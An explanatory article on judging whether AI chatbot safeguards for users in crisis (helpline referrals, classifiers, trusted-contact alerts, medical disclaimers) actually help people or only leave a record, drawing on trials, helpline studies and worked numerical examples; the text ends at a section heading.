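# Telling whether an AI chatbot's safeguards protect users or only leave a record

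## Tracing a safeguard from trigger to outcome

An AI chatbot is a program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. People use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for homework, computer code and travel plans, and many also talk to them about their troubles, including thoughts of suicide. The companies have responded with safeguards, which are product features or trained behaviors meant to prevent harm to users or other people. The most common is the crisis referral, a message that directs a user to a crisis line, an emergency service or other human help. In the United States, it usually gives 988, the number of the national suicide and crisis line. Companies also use disclaimers about the product's limits (such as "I am not a doctor" or "I am an AI"), prompts to take a break, alerts to parents or friends, and employee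 review of conversations.

A safeguard may change what happens to a person. It also leaves a record that the company can later show to a court, a regulator or a reporter, and the record is much easier to get than the effect. A log can establish that a crisis-line number appeared on a screen at 11:42 one night, but usually nobody knows whether the person called, got through and was safer afterwards. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, calls the crisis-line link the gold standard for a "safe response" but says that few data suggest it works.

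The best public figures on how many people are affected come from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, the first figure comes to 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). That would mean about 1.35 million people a week if the share held, which nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI's safety posts from the spring of 2026 call such conversations rare and give no new percentage.

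These numbers are rough. OpenAI warns that when something is this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate a lot. The count also covers only one product and leaves out people at risk who never type anything explicit.

### What companies build, and what each part records

In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) sort safeguards into three layers: the model, the product around it, and the company's policies. One conversation can pass through safeguards in all three.

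Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate replies during training. What counts as appropriate depends partly on feedback from people and partly on the company's own idea of Claude's character. Claude also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. It also trains them to refer users to 988, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or to an international directory. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that this training can become less reliable over a very long exchange, so a model that pointed to a hotline early on might later give an answer it should have refused.

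Trained behavior leaves little record. When a model declines a dangerous request, the refusal is a few lines of conversation that look like any other reply, and it may not be logged as a separate event. Companies mostly document training through test scores.

A classifier is a program that scores messages for signs of risk and can trigger a safeguard. Anthropic runs one on active Claude.ai conversations to detect possible suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's replies as well and blocks those that break its rules, but it has acknowledged that some got through because the classifier underestimated how serious they were. A classifier can produce a dated entry each time it flags a message. That entry can both help and hurt the company, because it is evidence that the detector worked and that the company's systems had registered the danger.

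When a classifier misses a risk, the chatbot's training sometimes makes up for it. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot built by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. A second AI model flagged 800 of the conversations for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a real risk in 80. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had offered crisis resources even though the classifier had not fired. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and degrees of danger, and the classifier did not fire when that user later wrote only in the code.

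Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that on Claude.ai, a product-level detection system separate from Claude shows a banner listing helplines for the user's location. After a user has seen the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours. The banner may also offer a safety plan through the nonprofit Koko, which is a short personal document listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic sends no conversations to the helplines or to Koko. This sensibly protects privacy, and it also means that Anthropic's record ends at about the point where the helpline's begins, and nothing links the two.

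Account rules set out who may use the product and on what terms. Anthropic requires users to affirm that they are 18 or over, flags accounts whose owners mention being younger, and disables those it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI allows teenagers and lets parents link their accounts to their teenager's and adjust settings. These rules leave a record in the form of a ticked box, a setting or a closed account.

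OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations and trained staff who review them in context, ban accounts, and notify the police when they see an imminent and credible risk to other people. For self-harm, reviewers may instead alert the parents of a teenager with a linked account. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets adults nominate a friend or relative to be alerted. Software detects a possible serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team decides whether to send a brief message with no transcript. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. The feature leaves an unusually full record of the nomination, the acceptance, the flag, and the reviewer's decision, with the time of each.

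This matters in court because American product-liability suits often claim that a product lacked adequate warnings (failure to warn) or that it was unsafe as designed, often because a safer design was feasible (design defect). A log of banners is more directly relevant to a failure-to-warn claim than to a design-defect claim.

### Counting messages, scoring replies, following people

An output measure counts what the safeguard did, such as referrals displayed, replies blocked, alerts sent, or minutes until review. These counts are exact and take little effort to collect, but they are easy to misread because risk is rare and detectors make mistakes.

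Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at risk. A classifier catches 90% of those, or 1,350, and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, or 9,985 people. The company logs 11,335 referrals, about 12% of which go to someone at risk. Loosening the threshold would raise the total, perhaps without reaching many more people at risk. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and accepts more false alarms in order to catch more true cases. That choice is defensible, but it makes the raw total nearly useless as a sign of benefit. In a small real-world example, Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 Ash conversations at random. Their AI judge flagged 11, and blinded clinicians confirmed 6 of those.

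A behavior test scores what the model says in scripted, simulated or recorded conversations. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) sent 17 chatbots the same scripted disclosures and refusals of help. In Anthropic's tests for flattery and for encouraging delusions, one AI model plays the user and another grades the conversation. Anthropic also takes real conversations that older versions of Claude handled poorly and checks whether a newer version can recover partway through. These tests are far more informative than a count of how often a safeguard triggers, since a model can display a hotline number and still say something terrible in the next line. But they test only text, and because nobody in a scripted conversation is in danger, a scripted test can't show whether a safeguard protects anyone.

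An outcome is what happens to a person afterwards: reaching help, attempting suicide, recovering. Terms such as "end-to-end" can obscure the difference between outcomes and the other two kinds of evidence. Stamatis and colleagues report an "end-to-end" failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, but the measurement stops at whether crisis resources appeared in the chat. It is a good result for the part of the process it covers. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm commits the company to regular review of its detection and responses, including their effectiveness, but does not name a user outcome that would show whether they work. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* counts six common types of response and lists evaluating "outcomes that actually matter" among the industry's unsolved problems.

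Outcomes are hard to observe, so researchers often use a surrogate outcome, which is easier to measure and assumed to track the one that matters. A click on a helpline link and a user's statement that they intend to call are both surrogates for a conversation with a counselor. Insel cautions that in the one study of uptake he knew of, nobody had verified how many of the users who said they intended to call did so.

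Even a true outcome proves little without an estimate of what would have happened to the same people without the safeguard. Nobody can observe this directly, and intuition is a poor guide to it. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move toward a crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation, so someone who is calmer an hour after seeing a banner might have been calmer anyway. Deaths are also hard to interpret, because they are rare even among people at high risk. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred such people, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If a company showed referrals to a hundred of them and ninety-six were alive two years later, that is what one would expect without any referral. One death after a referral would not show that referrals fail, either.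 Telling whether a safeguard works requires comparing similar groups with and without it, with enough people in each to detect a difference in a rare event.

### Where "theater" comes from

The word "theater" comes from the phrase "security theater," which Popik's *Security Theater* traces to *Beyond Fear* (2003). In that book, the security technologist Bruce Schneier applied the phrase to countermeasures that provide the feeling of security instead of the reality. It caught on as a name for the airport procedures that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

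Schneier has defined security theater in two slightly different ways, first by its purpose and later by its effect. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes it as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) describes it as measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. One of his examples shows why the difference matters. A maternity ward fitted newborns with electronic ankle tags that set off an alarm at the door. Abduction was rare, at about 1 in 375,000 births, and Schneier thought the tags were there mainly to reassure mothers. He said they also protected the hospital against lawsuits, because a jury would give more weight to a weeping mother's testimony than to a statistic. But the alarm would still sound if a stranger carried a baby out, so the tags could protect babies even if the hospital's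 motive was reassurance and legal protection.

For chatbots, it is more useful to define safeguards by their effect. Safeguard theater is a safeguard that shows effort to courts, regulators or the public but does not measurably change outcomes, whatever its makers intended. An effective intervention is a safeguard that makes outcomes better than they would have been without it. Motive does not determine which one a safeguard is, since engineers who care about users can build theater by accident and lawyers worried about liability can insist on something that saves lives. Conduct that someone chooses to reduce legal exposure, and not to help the person they serve, is called defensive practice. In *Why Smart Cops Do Dumb Things*, Schneier (2007) made a charge of this type against much American counterterrorism spending, which he thought protected officials from criticism after the next attack.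 He may be right, but evidence about officials' motives would not show whether the measures stopped anything.

Leaving a record therefore does not count against a safeguard. In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which are short factual notes about worrying moments in a user's earlier conversations. The system keeps them for a limited time and consults them when a serious concern arises. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that they improved results on behavior tests. A summary is a record meant to change what the chatbot says next, but it could be stored without having that effect.

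Missing evidence doesn't make a safeguard theater either. Showing that a safeguard "does not measurably change outcomes" requires a study large enough to detect a difference that matters. Most chatbot safeguards haven't been studied this way, so they are unproven. Effective safeguards may also be easy to overlook. Schneier remarked that the security measures that work are largely invisible, and something similar may be true of chatbots. A banner is easy to notice, while a model that consistently declines to discuss methods gives its maker little to display.

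### The chain, with numbers

A crisis referral helps only if the system detects the risk, the user sees the message and acts on it, someone answers, and the contact helps. To estimate how many people the referral helped, one has to count those who reach the end of this sequence and subtract those who would have sought help anyway.

The sequence resembles the Goldberg-Huxley model, which researchers have used for decades to study psychiatric care. In this model, as Saltz and Leibowicz summarize it, a person moves from distress to treatment through a series of filters (recognition, disclosure, referral, and access). Some people drop out at each filter because of cost, stigma, waiting lists, or fear that the police or a hospital will take over. Nepal and colleagues likewise point out that when a chatbot recommends help, the user may not seek it.

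The rates in the following example are illustrative. They describe no real product.

| Step | Share who get through | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk who use the chatbot | – | 1,000 |
| The system detects the risk | 90% | 900 |
| The user sees a referral | 99% | 891 |
| The user contacts the service | 6% | 53 |
| Someone answers | 80% | 43 |
| The contact helps | 30% | 13 |
| Less those who would have called anyway | half | 6 |

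The company's log records 891 referrals, so the company could truthfully report that nine in ten people at risk received one. About 13 of the thousand people at risk were better off after making contact, and about 6 were better off because of the safeguard.

The last row deserves care, since it is the one that no log contains. If half of the 53 callers would have called without any prompt, then 3% of the 891 were going to call regardless, and the referral raised the share from 3% to 6%. Written out, the benefit is

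N × d × s × (c₁ − c₀) × a × h

where N is the number of people at risk, d the share detected, s the share of those who see the message, c₁ the share who make contact with the referral in place, c₀ the share who would have done so without it, a the share of contacts answered and h the share of those that help. Here that is 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.99 × (0.06 − 0.03) × 0.80 × 0.30, or 6.4. Now change only c₀. If nobody would have called unprompted, the referral helped 13 people. If all 53 would have, it helped none. The log reads 891 in every case.

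This simplified formula leaves out people who take comfort from the message and never call, as well as any harm the safeguard does. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a chatbot that cuts off the conversation at a moment of crisis may in effect abandon the user. A full account would subtract anyone the safeguard left worse off. Other safeguards need other chains. The chain for a refusal to discuss methods is short because the user doesn't have to do anything. The chain for Trusted Contact starts before any crisis, when the user has to nominate somebody and that person has to accept the invitation within a week. Later, the reviewers have to agree that the danger is serious, and the friend has to read the message and get in touch.

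In the example, a designer might ask where effort would help most. The next table changes one rate at a time and keeps the share who would have called anyway at 3%.

| Change | People helped because of the safeguard |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Every detected user sees the referral (99% to 100%) | 6.5 |
| The system detects everyone at risk (90% to 100%) | 7.1 |
| The service answers every contact (80% to 100%) | 8.0 |
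| Contact helps twice as often (30% to 60%) | 12.8 |
| Twice as many users make contact (6% to 12%) | 19.2 |

Doubling the contact rate triples the benefit, because the current rate already includes the people who would have called anyway, so every additional caller is a gain. Even a rise from 6% to 7% would bring the total to 8.6, more than perfect detection and display could achieve together. This assumes that new callers are as likely as existing ones to get an answer and benefit from it, which may be optimistic if the helpline is already stretched.

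The ranking depends on the numbers. If a detector missed most people at risk, improving it should move to the top of the list. But a product that already detects risk well has little to gain from better detection. A company can measure detection and display from its own servers, while the contact step is harder to measure and improve. Insel suggests going beyond advising people to get help and building ways to connect them to it, such as a direct transfer to a crisis service or a person who books the appointment. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it planned one-click access to emergency services, which is aimed at the same step. To judge its effect, you would need to know how many more people got through with the button than without it.

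## Judging crisis referrals

Much of the evidence on whether people act on a referral comes from search engines, a peer-support app and a helpline's own website. Referrals work much the same way in a chatbot, so the findings probably carry over in part. But a chatbot user is already in a conversation when the referral appears, and may prefer to stay in it.

### Does showing the number change anything?

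Search engines began adding helpline notices to suicide-related results in 2010. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) looked for an effect in ten months of logs from Microsoft's Bing and a sample of browser records that also covered Google. Google then showed the notice in all four places they studied (the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan), but Bing did not show it in Hong Kong or Taiwan, which gave them something close to a comparison group. They found no significant difference between the search engines in how often people went on to search for suicide in general, for methods, or for help.

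The data are too thin to show that the notices do nothing. Judging from the percentages and P values, the Hong Kong comparison involved about 23 Bing users and 28 Google users, and the Taiwan comparison involved a few hundred people. The Bing logs were far larger, but the notice appeared in some countries and not in others, so the statistical model couldn't separate the effect of the notice from that of the country. Its estimate of how the notice changed clicking was 9.3 with a standard error of 34, which is too imprecise to show whether the notice increased or decreased clicking.

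The abstract also reports that displaying the notice made no difference to later suicide searches (P = .42), but that figure comes from comparing people who clicked the notice with people who didn't. Of those who clicked, 38.6% searched again, against 40.1% of the rest. People who click on a helpline differ from people who don't, so this comparison can't isolate the notice's effect. Cheng and Yom-Tov also point out that someone can read the number and dial it without clicking. They concluded that notices do no harm and that any benefit to search behavior is small, but this evidence is too weak to support either conclusion.

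Advertisements give a firmer count of calls. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign that ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019 and showed an ad to people who searched for suicide-related terms. The ad appeared 16,505 times and drew 664 clicks and 101 calls to the national hotline, at an average cost of $13.57 per call. A second campaign, in Australia in 2022, led to a website with personal stories, calming activities and hotline links. The researchers counted 23% of the people who clicked that ad as engaged, and spending more than two minutes on the site was enough to qualify.

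The paper's title calls this a randomized controlled trial, but the researchers randomized only whether Australian visitors saw a general page or one for their age group. (The general page did slightly better, with about 25% of visitors engaging, compared with 21%.) Everyone in both campaigns saw the ad, so nobody knows how many of the 101 calls would have happened without it. Some of the search terms were requests for help, and people who type those may well have been about to call anyway. Onie and colleagues cite reports that hotline banners raised calls by 10% in some cases. An increase in calls is the right thing to measure, but they don't explain how the figure was calculated.

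### One idea, two trials, two answers

If a helpline number alone does little, perhaps the platform could address whatever stops people from calling. Researchers have tested this idea in randomized trials on Koko, which now supplies safety plans to Claude users, and on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline.

In 2017 Koko was a for-profit peer-support network where anonymous users, mostly teenagers and young adults, posted about their troubles. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. (Morris co-founded Koko.) A classifier, with human moderators for the doubtful cases, then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis. Both versions gave these people a list of crisis services,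 and the control version did nothing more. In the other version, a bot also asked how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely." The rest saw a menu of common reasons for holding back, and tapping a reason opened a short reply. For example, users who feared a visit from the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

Some hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. In the group with the extra messages, 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group, but only 41% of participants answered. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as a no, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, and the gain shrinks from about nine percentage points to about four.

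The answers may not be reliable. Among people who told the app it had misread them and they were not in crisis, 41% later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these people had hidden a real crisis. That is possible, but some may instead have said they used a service when they hadn't, because the bot was friendly.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in the Netherlands in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. About 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the helpline's site. About 70% of them score as severe, and fewer than 10% continue to the page about contacting the helpline. The trial enrolled 1,222 people with severe scores who had not said they were likely to make contact. The site asked all of them why they might not want to talk to a counselor. Half then read a message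 that addressed their reason, with quotes from counselors and from someone who had sought help. The other half read the usual general advice. At the end, they could press a button to go to the helpline or to exit. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice.

| Study | What the comparison group got | Outcome | Result |
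|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Yom-Tov | No notice (Bing in Hong Kong and Taiwan) | Later searches | No significant difference |
| Onie and colleagues | A general page in place of an age-tailored one | Engagement with the page | 21% tailored, 25% general |
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | The list of services alone | Self-reported use, hours later | 48.9% with messages, 39.8% without |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues | The same question, then general advice | Pressing the helpline button | 33.1% tailored, 35.7% general |

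The most interesting explanation for why such similar messages gave different results is that the comparison groups differed. Koko's control group was never asked about its intentions, while both groups in the Dutch trial had to say what was holding them back. If the question itself prompts people to act and the reply adds little, Koko should show an effect and the Dutch trial should show none.

Other details fit this reading. On Koko, neither the kind of barrier people read about nor the number of barriers made a detectable difference to whether they used a service, and Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have played a causal role. In the Dutch trial, a third of each group pressed the helpline button, far above the site's usual 10%, even though the trial had excluded the people keenest to call. This comparison is loose, because study volunteers may be more willing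 than others and the trial put a helpline button directly in front of them. Still, testing the question on its own would be easy.

The barriers differed too. Koko's replies corrected factual mistakes, such as the idea that calling a hotline brings the police. Its designers chose not to address users' belief that they weren't in danger, since a few factual sentences can't settle whether they are and might offend. In the Dutch trial, the most common barrier, which 27% of participants chose, was thinking their problems were not serious enough.

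What the researchers counted also matters, because people press a button at once but have time for second thoughts before a report hours later. The Dutch participants who read the tailored message did rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. The helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they contacted it.

Chance may explain part of the gap between the Koko and Dutch results. Based on margins of error calculated from the published counts, the Koko result is compatible with a gain of 1.5 to 17 percentage points, and the Dutch result with anything from a 9-point loss to a 4-point gain. Both results are therefore compatible with a small benefit.

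More trials would help, but they have been hard to complete. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) tested a single-session exercise on social media in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, and noted that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that platforms automatically share. Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* tested a barrier-reduction message on RallyPoint, a network for American servicemembers and veterans, but the researchers stopped the trial because too few people joined. Syfrah, a site that tracks clinical trials, lists its enrollment as 29.

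Everyone in both barrier-message trials got a referral, so the trials measure the effect of adding a barrier message. They can't show how many people call because they saw a number, which a chatbot company would need to know about its banner.

### What happens when somebody gets through

Even when a referral leads to a call, the call may not help. In *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018 and judged 80% of them to be at high risk of bias and only one to be at low risk. Most studies compared callers at the start and end of a call or looked at them only once, and many left out the callers at greatest risk.

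Within those limits, callers tend to be in a better state at the end of a call than at the start. In a study of 100 taped calls to an Australian children's helpline, raters found that suicidal thinking fell significantly, although 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end. Some of that improvement might have happened without the call.

The quality of the help also varied widely. Researchers who listened in on 1,431 calls to an American network in 2003 and 2004 found that counselors never asked about suicidal thoughts in half of them and fell below minimum standards in about one in six. In four calls, the person answering told the caller to go ahead with suicide. Standards may well have risen since. In a later trial across the national lifeline, centers introduced a suicide-intervention course for counselors at randomly assigned times. Hoffberg and colleagues consider this trial the most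 robust study of immediate effects. The odds that a caller would seem less suicidal by the end of the call were 74% higher with a trained counselor. The trial didn't compare calling with not calling, but it does show that training can increase the share of calls that help.

Newer studies mostly have similar results. Gould and co-workers (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers for *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, and the vast majority thought their calls had helped. In *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that distress consistently fell in the short term after contact with a counselor by phone or text. A moderated forum where suicidal people talked to one another did worse, with 35% of users feeling better and 12% feeling worse. Longer-term effects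 are less certain. In one reviewed study, 44% of callers who were referred to mental health care went on to use it, so even a successful call often doesn't lead to treatment.

The best evidence that crisis lines save lives is a study led by Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and published in *JAMA* in April 2026. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) summarizes it. In July 2022, the three-digit 988 number replaced a ten-digit one. Patel and colleagues used death certificates going back to 1999 to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between then and December 2024 without the change. They projected 39,901 deaths, but there were 35,529, or 11% fewer.

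A projection like this can't separate the effect of 988 from the effects of everything else that changed after July 2022, and the US suicide rate was falling overall. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026, Associated Press) describes several checks the researchers ran for this reason. The drop was smaller among people over 65, who use the line less, and there was no similar change in England, which had no comparable line. In the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146%), deaths were 18.2% below projection, compared with 10.6% in states with low uptake.

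In the last pair of figures, more calling went with fewer deaths, as one would hope to see if the line works. But deaths fell almost as much in the low-uptake states as in the country as a whole. Those states had 988 too, so the line may explain some of their decline, though other causes probably contributed. States that promoted the line heavily may also have spent more on other mental health services. In *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Patel told Scientific American that "something might actually be working," which seems about right.

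If extra calls to 988 do prevent deaths, then a chatbot referral that produces extra calls is worth a great deal.

### Do referrals backfire?

Critics often argue that crisis referrals make people feel dismissed or ashamed, and that someone who confides in a chatbot and gets a phone number back may confide less next time. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly what people say about such messages, and much of it concerns similar features on social media.

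Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, surveyed 5,294 people, of whom 95% had a history of self-harm and 61% were 16 or 17. They recruited through a research register and social media, so the sample doesn't represent users in general. It does represent many of the people a referral is for. About half felt that the sources of help that platforms list were not relevant to them. (The paper gives 52.8%, but the count beside it works out to 47%.)

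Some more alarming numbers in the survey are easy to misapply. Half of respondents thought the message platforms send when another user has reported a post out of concern could make someone feel isolated or lonely. But the question was about "someone," not the respondent's own experience, and two-thirds of respondents called the same message helpful. Almost 90% of people who had lost a post because it showed healed scars said the removal had harmed them, which is a serious complaint about removing posts but little evidence about offering a phone number.

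In interviews, one participant described a fine line between being condescending and being helpful, and thought that advice to take a break from the screen might suit moderate depression but would be of little use to someone planning suicide. Another said the helpline numbers on TikTok were usually American, which is no help in Britain. These complaints are about bad referrals, most of which a company could fix.

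Most recorded reactions to actual offers of help have been favorable. One study in Spahn and colleagues' review analyzed 116 replies from users of an Israeli question-and-answer site after trained volunteers had written to them about suicidal posts. About 70% of the replies were positive and 10% were negative. However, people who felt insulted may not have replied, and a personal note from a volunteer is much warmer than a banner. On Koko, three-quarters of the people who answered the follow-up said the bot had done a good job of helping them. There was no significant difference between the versions, so pressing people about their reluctance did not visibly annoy them.

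Some users find referrals irrelevant or patronizing, but these studies don't show that a referral makes people more suicidal or less likely to seek help. They don't rule it out either, because that would require a comparison with people who received no referral. Any harm may depend largely on what the chatbot does next, particularly whether it repeats the number to someone who has already refused it.

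### Why keep them

Apart from legal requirements and fear of lawsuits, there is a decent case for crisis referrals because some people use them. In Marchant and colleagues' survey, 34% had at some point contacted one of the professional services that platforms list. On Koko, 69% of those who said they were very likely to use a service reported doing so. A referral is valuable to someone who wants help but doesn't know what number to call, even if only a few users in a hundred are in that position.

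Users also seem to accept crisis referrals as a normal part of a platform. Showing one costs a company almost nothing, but answering the call costs much more. According to Shastri, the proposed federal budget for 988 in fiscal year 2027 is $534.6 million, for an expected 11 million contacts. That is about $49 per contact, not counting state money, and experts already consider the line's funding insufficient. A chatbot that refers many people who don't need a crisis counselor leaves the helpline to pay for the unnecessary calls and makes other callers wait longer.

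A referral costs the company so little that even a small benefit justifies it, provided the harm is smaller. In the worked example above, the referral helped about 6 people in every 1,000 at risk. If it harmed another 6 by the same amount, there would be no net benefit. Nothing suggests harm on that scale, but the number is low enough that a company ought to look for it.

### What a better referral contains

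The obvious improvement is to offer text or chat alongside the phone. In Marchant and colleagues' survey, 80% said they would be more likely to seek or accept help if they could message someone. Koko users showed a similar preference, with 14.4% of the control group reporting that they had used a crisis text line and 4.6% a suicide hotline. Counselors seem to do about as well by text as by phone, so users give up little by choosing the one they prefer.

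A referral should also fit the user and where they live. It should list services in the user's own country, and local ones where they exist, which 57% of the survey's respondents said would make them more likely to seek help. It can also suggest turning to a health care provider, family or friends. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024* reports that among adults who sought help in a crisis, 53.2% turned to a health care provider and 39.8% to family or friends, while 17.5% contacted the 988 hotline. Asking "Is there someone you could be with tonight?" may help some people more than giving them a hotline number.

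A crisis referral should say what will happen after the user makes contact. On Koko, 42.5% of reluctant users didn't want the police called, and 30.7% considered their thoughts too intense to share. In a survey of 118 young adults in Oregon with suicidal thoughts, reported by MDedge, those who had never texted a crisis line mentioned embarrassment and doubts that it would work. A sentence or two can address these fears, but it has to be true, so it can't promise that the police will never come.

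A crisis referral should probably also ask people whether they will use the service and what might stop them. The Koko and Dutch trials together suggest, but don't prove, that asking these questions helps more than the reply that follows. A chatbot is well suited to asking them because it can respond to any answer, including "my problems aren't serious enough," which a fixed menu handles badly. The most common reason for reluctance on Koko, chosen by 53% of reluctant users, was that they just wanted to chat, so a referral that ends the conversation takes away what they came for.

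The full message might read: "You can text or call 988 right now, and you don't have to be in danger to use it. A counselor will ask what's going on, and they rarely send anyone to your door. Would you try it? If not, what puts you off?" Nobody has tested this wording, but a company could show it to half of the users who would otherwise see the standard banner and, with the helpline's cooperation, count how many in each group reach a counselor.

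## Judging disclaimers, reminders and break prompts

Disclaimers, reminders and break prompts can only help by changing how people use the chatbot, whereas a crisis referral gives them somewhere else to go. A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" has to change how much people rely on the chatbot's answers, ideally so that they still follow the good ones and check the bad ones. A reminder such as "I am an AI" has to change what people believe and, through that, what they do. A break prompt has to change how long people stay. These changes are far easier to measure than suicide attempts, and researchers have run several randomized experiments on them.

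### The vanishing medical disclaimer

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only when the answer explicitly stated the model's limits, as in "I am not qualified to give medical advice." The disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

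The yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medication safety. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 average weights that year's nine models equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most of the drop had happened by 2024.

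Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but the second number doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, so the average for the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count on the models people use at the end of 2026. Other tests give much higher rates, partly because they count different things. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025 for *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded such advice from their count. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and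 Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but only 28% of answers about images.

*Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* found that between 1.3% and 77.3% of answers included some kind of caution, depending on the model and the style of prompt. The safest reading is that "I am not a doctor" had become rare by early 2025, while advice to see one was still very common.

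Companies may have had a commercial reason to drop the disclaimers. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* reports MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn's suggestion that removing them makes people worry less about bad advice and use the product more. But whether anyone is worse off depends on how often the answers are wrong and whether a disclaimer would have stopped people from acting on the wrong ones.

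Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions, gets 100 wrong, and half of the users act on what they read. Fifty people act on a wrong answer. If a disclaimer on every answer cuts the share who act from 50% to 45%, it stops five people from acting on a wrong answer, but also stops 45 from acting on a right one. If a newer model without a disclaimer gets only 50 questions wrong, 25 people act on a wrong answer, compared with 45 for the older model with the disclaimer.

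These numbers are invented, but Sharma and colleagues did find that models with more accurate readings of medical images used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). They consider this dangerous because people may trust a fluent and usually correct model too much. The worry is reasonable, but they studied only the models' output and did not measure how readers used it.

A disclaimer would be more useful if it appeared mainly on bad answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* looked for this pattern in answers to ten fictional eye emergencies. DeepSeek R1's rate of disclaimers had almost no linear relationship with its rate of potentially harmful answers.

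### Do warnings make people check?

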